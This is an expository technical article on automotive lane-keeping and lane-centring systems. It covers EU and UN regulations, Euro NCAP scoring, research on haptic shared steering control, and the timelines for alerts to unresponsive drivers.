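A sleepy driver whose car made four corrections of two seconds each would get these signals:

| Correction | Time | Visual signal | Sound |
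|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 2 s | None |
| Second | 50 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Third | 100 s | 2 s | At least 12 s |
| Fourth | 150 s | 2 s | At least 22 s |

The 180-second interval is rolling, so only corrections in the three minutes before the latest one count. A driver who needs a short correction every four minutes never hears the alert. If nobody is steering and the car wanders from one marking to the other, the third correction could come within about 15 seconds of the first.

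A driver who glances away may need one correction, but several within three minutes, with no steering from the driver, suggest that the driver is asleep, has been distracted for a long time or is leaving the steering to the car. Because the warning sounds only if the driver has not been steering, drivers who are in control do not hear it, for instance when they keep touching the line on a narrow road. But the rules set no minimum for what counts as steering, so a small movement of a dozing driver's hands might prevent the warning sound. The rules also do not require the car to slow down if the driver ignores the warning.

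Testers check the signals by driving toward the lane line until the car makes three corrections within 180 seconds. They also have to keep one correction going for more than 10 seconds, which takes over 200 metres of track at 72 km/h. If the track is too short, the authority may accept documents instead.

### Switching the system off

Carmakers do not have to provide an off switch. If they do, the system must come back on in full each time the car is switched on, so drivers who dislike the corrections have to repeat the two-step procedure for turning it off on every trip. This is a nuisance, but it also means that a driver who turns the system off in annoyance at roadworks will have it again the next time they start the car.

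While the system is off, the dashboard must show a constant light. The same light may also indicate a fault, so a driver cannot always tell whether the system has failed or been turned off. The car must check itself continuously and also show the light for mechanical problems, such as a misaligned sensor. Inspectors can use the light at periodic roadworthiness tests to see whether the system is working.

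The car may also switch the system off by itself, for example when it is driving off-road, being towed or pulling a trailer, or when the driver has turned off stability control. The carmaker must list these situations for the approval authority, and the system must switch back on as soon as the situation ends. The car may suppress a correction while emergency braking or stability control is acting.

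### Road edges, oncoming cars and overtaking cars

Some cars can also respond to dangers that the European rules leave out. Euro NCAP, a consumer organisation that tests new cars and gives them star ratings, calls this emergency lane keeping in its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026). This is easily confused with the EU's emergency lane-keeping system, which does not have to detect road edges or other vehicles.

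To respond to a road edge, the system has to find where the paved surface meets grass or gravel. This boundary is usually less distinct than a painted line and varies far more between roads.

To avoid oncoming traffic, the system has to detect the other vehicle and predict whether the two paths will meet. If so, it steers the car back into its lane, even if the line is dashed. Two cars approaching each other at 80 km/h each close the gap at 44 metres per second, so they are 133 metres apart three seconds before they meet. The gentle correction described earlier takes 1.25 seconds to stop a drift, while the cars come 56 metres closer. An emergency correction therefore has to begin well before the last second or steer much harder.

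The overtaking variant detects vehicles approaching from behind in the next lane. It must work even when the indicator is on, because a driver may signal and pull out without noticing a car in the blind spot. In an ordinary drift, an active indicator is a reason to suppress the correction, but here it is a sign that a collision is more likely.

### How consumer tests score these systems

Euro NCAP (2025) describes its 2026 changes as the largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. The lane-departure tests now carry up to 20 points.

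| Test | Points | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards a road edge | 5 | Go no more than 0.1 m past the edge |
| Oncoming car | 2.5 | Avoid contact |
| Overtaking car | 2.5 | Avoid contact |
| Oncoming motorcyclist | 2.5 | Stay more than 0.3 m clear |
| Overtaking motorcyclist | 2.5 | Stay more than 0.3 m clear |
| Driver acceptance | 5 | Correct gently and take account of the driver's attention |

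The road-edge test is considerably harder than the European approval test. It covers speeds from 50 to 100 km/h and drifts of up to 0.7 metres per second. At a sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, a car drifting that fast needs 0.49 metres to stop its drift. Since it may go 0.1 metres past the edge, it would have to begin correcting at least 0.39 metres before the edge. For the most demanding combinations, a car that fails to steer back can still earn half the credit with a warning the driver feels.

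In half of the overtaking tests, the car drifts without signalling. In the other half, the test driver indicates about a second before steering towards the next lane, where another vehicle is coming past 10 km/h faster. The car must prevent the collision in both cases.

The driver-acceptance points are for systems that drivers are likely to leave switched on. Two of the five depend on how the correction feels. Holding the wheel against it must take no more than 3 newton-metres, plus a 0.5 tolerance, well below the 9.5 that European law allows on a typical wheel. The car must also meet one of two further conditions:

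- If the correction turns the steering wheel by 5 degrees or more, the wheel must not turn too fast. The limit rises from 20 degrees per second in the slowest drifts to 40 in faster ones.
- Two seconds after its closest approach to the edge, the car must not have swung further across the lane than the line it was following before the drift.

Cars that correct by braking single wheels cannot earn any of the five points.

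A car earns the other three points by linking corrective steering to driver monitoring, usually through a camera aimed at the driver's face. When the driver is watching the road and steering in a way that suggests an intended move, the car must withhold the correction or make it much easier to override. It must return to full sensitivity as soon as the monitoring classes the driver as distracted or impaired, and within a second if the monitoring can no longer determine the driver's state. Full sensitivity always applies at a road edge or when other traffic is in danger.

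Tracking where the driver is looking deals with the problem that led the European Commission to exclude dashed lines, because it gives much better evidence of intent than the indicator and the steering alone. But a mistake by the monitoring camera could weaken a correction that the driver needed.

Carmakers have considerable influence on the score. Each one predicts which combinations of speed and drift its car will pass, and Euro NCAP checks a few at random, normally three in the standard range of each scenario and two in a wider range. A car that passes only one of the three standard tests gets a third of the score for that range if the predictions come from simulations that meet Euro NCAP's requirements, and nothing if they are only the carmaker's own claims. Testers do not normally drive the road-edge test above 80 km/h because of the risk of damage, so carmakers must supply evidence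 for higher speeds. The track tests take place in dry weather, and the evidence for rain, fog and low sun comes from the carmakers' own road data. A high score is therefore good evidence of how a car performs on a clear day, but weaker evidence of how it performs on a wet night.

The United States does not yet give car buyers a score for lane keeping like the one in Europe. When NHTSA decided to add lane-keeping assistance to its consumer programme, it also set out a ten-year plan for further changes. The new tests were due to start with model year 2026, but in September 2025 NHTSA postponed them to model year 2027 and continued to recommend the older technologies in the meantime. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*, the agency has since proposed delaying its planned rating of crash-avoidance technology by another year, and asked for comments by 16 October 2026.

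### From EU law to UN Regulation 178

The European rules now have an international counterpart, UN Regulation 178, which came into force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Australia proposed it in September 2024, using the EU text as its basis (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on Emergency Lane Keeping System (ELKS)*, 2024). In June 2025 all 37 countries and other parties present at the vote supported it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)*). Governments then had six months to object, and blocking it would have required objections from more than a fifth of them (United Nations, 2025).

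The Australian Government's published draft also keeps the EU's escalating signals but differs slightly on the off switch. The system must turn back on when the driver starts the car again, but an automatic restart at traffic lights does not count. Otherwise, in a car with a stop-start engine, a system the driver had switched off could turn back on at every red light.

The regulation applies only to cars and vans that have such a system. It does not oblige any country to require one, but a country that wants to do so can use it, as Australia has. Australia's rule came into force in March 2026, and IGARR's *Australia* (2026) reports that it will apply to new models from 1 March 2028 and to all new vehicles a year later. Both dates are four months later than in the consultation draft.

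Australia has also tried to go further than the EU. Its representative suggested adding roads without lane markings at a UN meeting in January 2026, according to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R178* (2026). Germany's representative pointed out that Euro NCAP would test road edges at only five to seven laboratories, where the edges' characteristics are well known, whereas a regulation has to work for every kind of edge on real roads. The carmakers' international association thought the proposal came too early because the Euro NCAP test was not yet fully developed, and Japan wanted to wait for research results.

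Australia's formal proposal followed in April. It lists much more modest changes: updated references to lane markings, protection against electrical and magnetic interference, and a requirement that the handbook tell drivers when the system switches itself off. A May revision, also on GlobalAutoRegs, extended the transition period to 1 September 2030.

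## Continuous lane centring and guiding forces on the wheel

Lane centring steers continuously, so it has to follow the road round bends as well as keep away from the markings. Its motor acts on the same steering wheel as the driver's hands, and much of the research concerns how much force it should apply.

### From lane position to steering command

Many times a second, the software chooses a look-ahead point in the middle of the lane, typically about a second in front of the car, and calculates how to steer towards it. If it reacted only to the car's present position, it would always steer late, because the car takes time to respond.

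The lane model gives the car's distance from the middle of the lane (the sideways error, $e$), the heading error ($\theta$) and the road's curvature ($\kappa$). Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so a bend with a radius of 800 metres has a curvature of 0.00125 per metre.

A simple method called pure pursuit steers the car along the circular arc that leads to the look-ahead point. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used it for the automated steering in a driving simulator. If the point is a distance $L$ ahead, the arc has a curvature of about

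$$\kappa_{cmd} = \kappa + \frac{2\theta}{L} + \frac{2e}{L^2}$$

with $\theta$ in radians. The first term follows the bend, and the other two remove the car's errors.

Take a car at 72 km/h in a left-hand bend with a radius of 800 metres. It is 0.2 metres to the right of the middle and points 0.3 degrees (0.0052 radians) too far right. With a look-ahead distance of 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, the command is

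$$\kappa_{cmd} = 0.00125 + 0.00035 + 0.00044 = 0.00204 \text{ per metre}$$

To follow a circle with a radius of about 490 metres, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a steering ratio of 15 to 1 needs a steering wheel angle of 4.7 degrees, compared with 2.9 degrees for the bend alone.

Halving the look-ahead distance to 15 metres doubles the heading term and quadruples the sideways term, so the corrective sideways acceleration rises from 0.32 to 0.99 metres per second squared. The car returns to the middle sooner, but it reacts sharply to small errors in the lane model and may start to weave. If the distance is very long, the car steers smoothly but cuts across the inside of bends.

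The software can send the steering a target angle, and a second control loop then varies the motor's torque until the wheel reaches that angle. Alternatively, the software can convert the errors directly into a torque, and the wheel settles where the motor, the driver's hands and the resistance of the tyres balance.

*Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving* (Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that used a torque command in a Volvo truck. The software predicted the truck's position 0.6 seconds ahead. For medium-sized errors it applied 3.36 newton-metres per metre of predicted sideways error, plus a contribution for heading, so a predicted error of 0.3 metres produced about 1 newton-metre before the heading term. The rate was lower for small errors and higher for large ones, because earlier studies suggested that a constant rate would often make the motor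 oppose the driver.

### Why bends are hard

Speed, radius and sideways acceleration are related in a bend just as they are in a correction:

$$a = \frac{v^2}{R} = v^2\kappa$$

A road that slopes down towards the inside of a bend supplies part of the acceleration needed to follow the bend. At 100 km/h on a radius of 800 metres, a slope of 5 per cent supplies about half. Wang and colleagues assume that the steering torque is proportional to the remaining acceleration.

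The system also has to build up this acceleration as the car enters the bend. Road engineers usually put a transition between the straight and the bend, in which the curvature increases gradually. At constant speed the car covers $v$ metres of road each second, so the curvature under it changes at $v$ times the change per metre, $d\kappa/dx$. The acceleration must therefore grow at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = v^2 \cdot v\,\frac{d\kappa}{dx} = v^3\,\frac{d\kappa}{dx}$$

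Engineers call this rate jerk. The motor's torque has to rise in proportion to the jerk, so the demand on the steering grows with the cube of the speed. The table shows this demand on a level road that goes from a straight into a bend with a 500-metre radius.

| Speed | Sideways acceleration in the bend | Jerk with a 100 m transition | Jerk with a 20 m transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | 0.16 m/s³ | 0.8 m/s³ |
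| 100 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 0.43 m/s³ | 2.1 m/s³ |
| 130 km/h | 2.6 m/s² | 0.94 m/s³ | 4.7 m/s³ |

Between the top and bottom rows the speed less than doubles, but the jerk rises almost sixfold.

Suppose a carmaker limits how fast the motor's torque may change, so that the sideways acceleration can grow by only 1 metre per second squared each second. At 100 km/h on the short transition, the bend requires 1.5 metres per second squared after 0.7 seconds, but the car reaches it only after 1.5 seconds. By then the car is half a metre outside the lane centre and still moving outwards at 0.6 metres per second. In a 3.5-metre lane, the outer tyres of a car 1.85 metres wide would touch the marking about half a second later, unless the system or the driver steered more sharply than the bend requires.

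With a limit on the total torque or steering angle, the car may enter the bend correctly but cannot turn tightly enough to stay on it, however long the transition is.

Skilled human drivers avoid much of this problem. Wang and colleagues found that these drivers tend to move towards the inside as they enter a bend, which leaves room to run wide, while the systems in the study aimed for the middle and drifted outwards. The researchers recommend that road engineers build longer transitions, change the slope of the road gradually and consider lower speed limits at sharp bends. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h roughly halves the jerk.

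### Limits on acceleration and jerk

The old text of UN Regulation 79 allowed continuous steering only at parking speeds. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) allows it at higher speeds as a category B1 "automatically commanded steering function". The carmaker declares a maximum sideways acceleration for each speed range, and the system must keep the car from crossing a lane marking as long as following the road requires less than that.

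For cars and vans, the declared maximum lateral acceleration may not exceed 3 metres per second squared. The regulation also requires it to be at least 0.5 between 60 and 100 km/h and 0.8 between 100 and 130 km/h. The table converts these figures into the tightest level bend that the system has to follow.

| Speed | Lowest maximum a carmaker may declare | Tightest bend at that value | Tightest bend at 3 m/s² |
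|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 800 m | 130 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 1,540 m | 260 m |
| 130 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | 1,630 m | 430 m |

Two cars that meet the regulation can therefore perform very differently. At 100 km/h, one may follow a bend with a radius of 300 metres, while the other may reach its steering limit on a bend of 1,000 metres. The minimum permitted limit on lateral acceleration is zero below 60 km/h and falls to 0.3 m/s² above 130 km/h.

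The jerk that the system causes, averaged over any half second, must not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. If the camera mistakes a repaired crack for a marking and the system steers as hard as these limits allow, the sideways acceleration reaches 3 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds, and the car moves about 0.8 metres sideways in the first second. That is almost the whole gap between the tyre and the marking in a 3.5-metre lane, so even a car within the limits leaves the driver only about a second to intervene.

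The system must keep steering when a bend requires more than the declared maximum. If the driver is not steering and a front tyre begins to cross the marking, the car must also show a warning light and give a sound or haptic signal. In a sharp bend this warning may come very late, because the car is already running wide.

Category B1 covers any function that helps keep the car within its lane. The regulation does not require it to aim for the middle unless the driver has activated a function that also changes lanes on command.

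### Sharing the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the motor's torque guides the driver's hands without taking over the steering. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines it as control in which the human and the automation both exert forces on a control, such as a steering wheel, whose position still directly determines what the vehicle does. The driver can feel which way the system is pushing and can follow, resist or ignore it.

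The usual alternative is traded control, in which the driver and the system take turns steering. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, trace the distinction to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, in which people and computers share control when they work on the same task at the same time and trade it when they do so at different times. Warnings do not count as shared control, because the driver does all the steering.

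A common way to produce the guiding torque is to imitate a spring. The software calculates the best steering-wheel angle and pulls the wheel towards it, more strongly the further the wheel is from that angle. In the earlier example, the bend alone needed 2.9 degrees and the system's target was 4.7. To hold the wheel at 2.9 degrees, the driver has to resist 0.9 newton-metres from a soft spring of 0.5 newton-metres per degree, or 3.6 newton-metres from a stiff one of 2 newton-metres per degree.

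Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. With no stiffness, the driver steers alone. If the spring is too stiff for the driver to overcome, the car steers itself. The level can be anywhere in between and can change during a drive. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system for teaching race driving. It starts with full assistance, at which the motor is meant to cancel out the learner's torque, and gradually reduces it to none.

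Abbink and colleagues argue that drivers should always remain in control, receive continuous feedback about what the automation is doing, interact with it continuously, and gain better performance or a lighter workload. They see shared control as a promising way to meet all four conditions. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* argues against systems that switch off when the driver steers, on the assumption that such systems give the impression that the automation can replace the driver, which may encourage drivers to disengage.

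De Winter and colleagues disagree about shared and traded control. One argues that shared control avoids known problems of automation, such as loss of awareness and skill, while another argues that traded control is the most promising way to improve road safety. They agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones.

### Weak or strong guidance

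A stiffer spring keeps the car closer to its intended path, but the driver has to work harder to overrule it. According to Abbink and colleagues, designers mostly set the stiffness by trial and error, and none of the fixed-stiffness studies they reviewed explained the choice. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, still found no guidelines in the literature for choosing the stiffness.

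Some researchers have tried varying the stiffness with the danger. An early version stiffened as the car moved away from the middle of the lane. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, point out that this increased the conflict between motor and driver, because it also pushed against drivers who were content to be slightly off-centre. They based the stiffness on the time to line crossing instead, so that guidance could stay gentle when the car was off-centre but in no danger of leaving the lane.

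Most experiments show that guidance improves steering. *The Effect of Haptic Support Systems on Driver Performance* (Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 70 studies of warnings and guidance in driving. All but two of the studies of guidance for keeping in lane or steering through bends found a statistically significant improvement over unaided driving. Across guidance systems for steering and for following other cars, four studies found that drivers made fewer or smaller control movements, and four found that they used more force. These results are compatible, since a driver can hold the wheel steadier while pushing harder against it.

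Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested continuous guidance in *Sharing control with haptics* (2012). According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on haptic signals in automated cars, they found that guidance improved drivers' performance and reduced their steering activity.

### Continuous guidance or guidance only near the edge

A system can guide the driver only when the car strays too far, an approach researchers call bandwidth guidance. It resembles corrective steering, although experimental systems usually act well before the car reaches the lane marking.

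In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, 32 people drove at a fixed 100 km/h on an empty road with a lane 3.6 metres wide. Each drove once without guidance and once with each of four guidance systems. Two of the systems began guiding when they predicted that the car would be more than 0.5 metres off-centre one second later. One of these stopped as soon as the predicted error fell below 0.5 metres, while the other guided the car back to within 0.1 metres of the middle. The remaining two guided continuously, one twice as strongly as the other. The researchers also calculated how far from the middle each system would keep the car if nobody held the wheel. Near the end of every drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend.

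| Guidance | Average distance from the middle | The same with nobody holding the wheel | Driver's average torque | Largest distance from the middle after the guidance stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | – | 0.64 N·m | 0.46 m |
| Only beyond 0.5 m | 0.21 m | 0.49 m | 0.67 N·m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond 0.5 m, then back to the middle | 0.19 m | 0.33 m | 0.74 N·m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous, gentle | 0.16 m | 0.29 m | 0.85 N·m | 0.56 m |
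| Continuous, strong | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 0.93 N·m | 0.68 m |

With gentle continuous guidance, the driver and system together kept the car closer to the middle of the lane than either did alone. Strong guidance would have done nearly as well without a driver. Some drivers almost let go of the wheel, while others resisted the guidance. Strong guidance comes close to automation, even though the driver can still turn the wheel.

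All four systems prevented large errors about equally well, so continuous guidance helped only with small deviations, which rarely matter for safety. Drivers were more satisfied with the gentle continuous version than with the one that switched on and off at 0.5 metres, which some found annoying and hard to interpret.

Roozendaal and colleagues then compared continuous and bandwidth guidance on a test track, in a truck 2.5 metres wide. A 3.6-metre lane left only 0.55 metres on each side, so their bandwidth systems began guiding at a predicted error of 0.4 metres. Fifteen Volvo employees drove at 85 km/h, with and without a distracting task on a tablet. All three systems reduced lane departures by similar amounts, although the researchers had expected continuous guidance to give better lane keeping. They had also expected it to be less popular, but drivers rated it more satisfying and easier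 to use than the simpler of the two bandwidth systems. The sample was small and familiar with driver assistance, but the drivers' preference for continuous guidance agrees with the simulator result.

### Lane changes and obstacles

Guidance towards the middle of the lane is unhelpful when the driver has a good reason to leave it. Abbink and colleagues describe a study by Griffiths and Gillespie in which guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 per cent. When the researchers put objects in the middle of the lane, however, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, because the system did not detect the objects and kept steering towards them. Petermeijer and colleagues found a second study with the same result.

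Drivers sometimes forget to indicate, so switching the guidance off when they do indicate would not always stop it from resisting a lane change. A Delft team led by Tsoi instead let the system change its target to the next lane, based on the surroundings and on how hard the driver pushed the wheel. Changing lanes then felt like pushing the car over a small hill, which was less steep with the indicator on. According to *Buzz Buzz*, drivers still used more torque at the start of a lane change than they did without guidance, but they kept their lane better and felt comfortable.

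To help drivers avoid sudden obstacles, another Delft group reduced the stiffness of the wheel around the straight-ahead angle. In the most urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel tended to turn away from the obstacle and the driver had to apply force to keep heading towards it. The driver chose which side to steer to, and the system then helped complete the manoeuvre. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers in the simulator crashed less often than without support, used less force and responded at least 0.1 seconds sooner.

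### When guidance fails or stops

People who get used to a force on the wheel may steer badly for a moment when it disappears. Researchers call this an after-effect, and it appears in the last column of the Delft table. Drivers with strong guidance had kept within 0.27 metres of the middle in a similar bend earlier in the drive. When the guidance stopped, they strayed 0.68 metres on average, compared with 0.46 metres for people who had steered unaided throughout. Bandwidth guidance caused no clear after-effect, probably because drivers had steered for themselves nearly all the time.

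The after-effects were brief, and the average driver would still have been inside the lane in a car of normal width. The researchers also argued that the danger was modest, because drivers who had just lost strong guidance came, at their closest, an average of 3.7 seconds from crossing the line, compared with 2.4 seconds for unaided drivers during the main part of the drive. This comparison unfairly favours guidance, because the main part was more than 10 kilometres long and the bend after the switch-off less than 400 metres, which gave unaided drivers far more chances to record a low value. In the same bend, unaided drivers came, at their closest, an average of 5.2 seconds from crossing the line.

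A system can also keep steering, but in the wrong direction. In a simulator study by George and colleagues, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at 50 km/h. In every assisted drive the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The drivers used both shared control and a form of traded control in which the automation gave way as soon as they applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque.

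With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed a lower peak torque and kept a longer time to collision. The driver's torque and the motor's conflicted about as much in both modes. The result supports the idea that drivers notice errors sooner when they are already steering, but the researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, which could explain part of the difference. They had also told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, so the drivers were probably more alert than people are on an ordinary commute.

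The more the motor and the driver pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Some said shared control made them feel more in control, and one felt less responsible when the wheel forced particular moves. Drivers who reacted later tended to say they had more control, so a feeling of control is a poor guide to how quickly someone will catch an error.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sessions of a few hours at most. Petermeijer and colleagues found only four studies that followed drivers for longer, and three were about warnings. The fourth tested guidance, with a follow-up one week later.

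## What the car does when the driver does not respond

Lane centring keeps the car in its lane even if the driver falls asleep, so the car does not drift over a marking and set off the lane-departure warning. The sleeping driver still cannot react to a stopped lorry ahead, so the car has to monitor the driver as well as the road. If it finds no sign that the driver is attending, it gives increasingly strong alerts. If the driver still does not respond, it either stops steering or brings itself to a halt.

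### Detecting hands and eyes

The cheapest way to check for hands on the wheel is with the power steering's torque sensor, but it barely registers a still hand. Two hands resting on opposite sides of the rim can also cancel each other out, because one pulls the wheel left and the other pulls it right.

Drivers often get warnings while they are holding the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, studied 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's lane centring relied entirely on a steering torque sensor to detect whether the driver was holding the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, and had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them.

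The sensor can also register a weight on the wheel as a hand. A one-pound weight strapped to the side of a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres produces a steady torque of about 0.85 newton-metres. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), a test procedure for systems that combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, tests for this. Testers fasten an ankle weight to the rim, the driver holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands, and the car must give an alert within 15 seconds.

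A capacitive steering wheel rim contains a conductive layer whose electrical properties change when a hand touches it. It can detect a motionless hand and is less likely to register a strapped-on weight as a hand. It cannot distinguish a firm grip from a resting finger, and it does not monitor the driver's eyes, so a driver with one hand on the rim and a phone in the other passes the check.

A camera facing the driver can estimate where the head is pointing and, if it is good enough, where the eyes are looking. A driver can face forwards and lower only the eyes to a phone held behind the wheel, so IIHS runs one test in which the driver lowers only the eyes to the centre of the wheel and another in which the head goes down too. Testers also cover the lens with foil and the driver's face with thin cloth to see whether the system detects that it can no longer monitor the driver. Testers don't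 wear sunglasses in the eye tests, so a good result is weak evidence of how well a camera works with them.

None of these sensors can detect a wandering mind, so a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else can pass every check. UNECE acknowledges this limit in the introduction to UN Regulation 171, the rule for supervised assistance, and ETSC raises it as an objection to relying on gaze.

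### Hands-off warnings and shut-off under Regulation 79

UN Regulation 79 checks only the hands. The 2018 text sets these steps for lane centring above 10 km/h:

1. After at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, the car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel.
2. After at most 30 seconds, the hands or the wheel in the picture turn red and a warning sounds.
3. At most 30 seconds after the sound begins, the system switches itself off. It then gives a different, emergency sound for at least five seconds or until the driver takes the wheel.

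If the driver lets go of the wheel at 100 km/h, the car can travel almost 1.7 kilometres before the system must shut off, after which neither the driver nor the system is steering.

A later version of the regulation, in force since January 2022, added a "risk mitigation function", an automated emergency response for when the driver becomes incapacitated or unresponsive, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025). Regulation 171 makes this function compulsory for the systems it covers. That requirement does not apply to lane centring approved under Regulation 79, even if cruise control is running at the same time, unless the carmaker declares the lane centring to be part of a Regulation 171 system. Two new cars with similar features can therefore follow different timetables.

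### Hands and eyes under Regulation 171

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The system must at least track the direction of the driver's gaze, and looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. The system may use head position when it cannot determine the gaze or when head position can be determined sooner.

If the driver takes both hands off the wheel for more than five seconds, the car must show a hands-on request. It may wait up to five seconds longer while the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It must add a sound or a haptic signal within ten seconds of the first request.

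The deadlines are shorter when the driver looks away. After five seconds, the car must give an eyes-on request, which combines a visual signal with a sound or a haptic signal unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen it. The car must strengthen the request within three more seconds. At most five seconds after that, it must give a direct control alert, which tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately.

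If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop within ten seconds of the first strengthened alert. This goes well beyond the EU's rule for repeated corrections, which requires only that the alerts get longer. The table compares the latest permitted times, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away, with what IIHS requires for a good rating.

| Step | Regulation 79, hands off | Regulation 171, hands off | Regulation 171, hands off but eyes on the road | Regulation 171, eyes off the road | IIHS good rating, hands and eyes off |
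|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 15 s | 5 s | 10 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger alert | 30 s | 15 s | 20 s | 8 s | 20 s |
| Instruction to take over | – | – | – | 13 s | – |
| Final response | Off by 60 s | Stop begins by 25 s | Stop begins by 30 s | Stop begins by 18 s | Slowdown begins by 35 s |

The 18-second timetable would apply to a driver who falls asleep with slack hands, provided that the camera recognises closed eyes as a gaze away from the road. At 130 km/h the car covers 650 metres in that time. A carmaker may skip steps or start with a stronger alert, so a car can respond sooner.

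A driver could avoid reaching the five-second limit on looking away by glancing briefly at the road. The regulation lets the system treat a driver as attentive again once the gaze has returned to the road for a set time, which can be as short as 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away without reaching the limit. Carmakers must have a strategy against repeated glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road or giving the eyes-on request immediately. The original text leaves the details to them and the approval authority.

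The car must also be able to check for problems such as drowsiness when the driver has given no input for a long time. If it has begun more than one emergency stop during a drive because the driver was inattentive, it must prevent the driver from switching the system on again until the car is next started.

### Hands-free driving and the latest amendments

The times above come from the original text of Regulation 171. The 01 series of amendments, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets a system omit hands-on requests and begin some manoeuvres itself. When drivers are allowed to take their hands off the wheel, the car loses one of its two main signs of disengagement and relies much more on the camera.

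The 02 series, which contains the changes that the working party endorsed in January 2026, was adopted in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It strengthens the requirements for driver monitoring and warnings but lets the system begin manoeuvres on roads other than motorways. If it takes as long to come into force as Regulation 178 did, it will apply from about January 2027.

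China's representative asked whether there was evidence that earlier versions of the rules were safe enough before regulators amended them again, and Norway's asked a similar question. The task force chair replied that each round of amendments adds new uses rather than correcting safety deficiencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair's reply did not address whether such evidence exists. The chair of the parent working party said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.

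In May 2026 the working party sent a further change to a vote planned for November. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft could let cars with the 01 series omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, they may be legally open to pedestrians and cyclists. A hands-free driver might therefore have to react to a cyclist on the edge of the lane, which makes a gaze check that cannot detect inattention more of a concern.

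### Regulation 157: the system drives

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. The driver does not have to supervise, so the car may offer other activities on its built-in screens, and a request to watch the road would serve no purpose. The driver must still be able to take over when the motorway ends or the markings disappear.

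The car checks that the driver is available by monitoring signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, which is the formal request to take over. Unbuckling the seat belt, or leaving the seat for more than a second, triggers a transition demand directly.

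The demand to take over starts with a visual signal and a sound or haptic signal. Within four seconds it must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a haptic warning. The car keeps driving during the demand. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

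Under Regulation 171, the car must begin to stop within ten seconds of the first strengthened alert, because nobody is supervising it in the meantime. Under Regulation 157, it must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand before it begins to stop, unless there is a severe failure, because it can still drive itself and someone who was reading needs time to look up and understand the traffic.

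An automated car can therefore take longer than an assisted car to stop for a sleeping driver. Suppose the driver falls asleep just after the last sign of availability. The car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for another 15 and then wait at least 10 before it starts the manoeuvre, a total of 55 seconds. This is close to the 60 seconds under Regulation 79, but Regulation 157 requires the car to deal competently with the traffic throughout.

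When the system knows in advance that it will have to stop driving, for example at the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to come to a standstill before that point. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The system must therefore issue the demand at least about 520 metres ahead, and earlier if it brakes more gently.

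### Switching off or stopping

If the system just switches off when the driver does not respond, nobody is steering the car. On a straight road, the tyres of a 1.85-metre-wide car travelling at 100 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane reach the marking after about 8.5 seconds if the car points only 0.2 degrees off the lane direction. In a bend with a radius of 800 metres, the same car's tyres reach it after about 1.3 seconds if the steering returns to straight ahead. The car may also keep its speed if the cruise control is still on.

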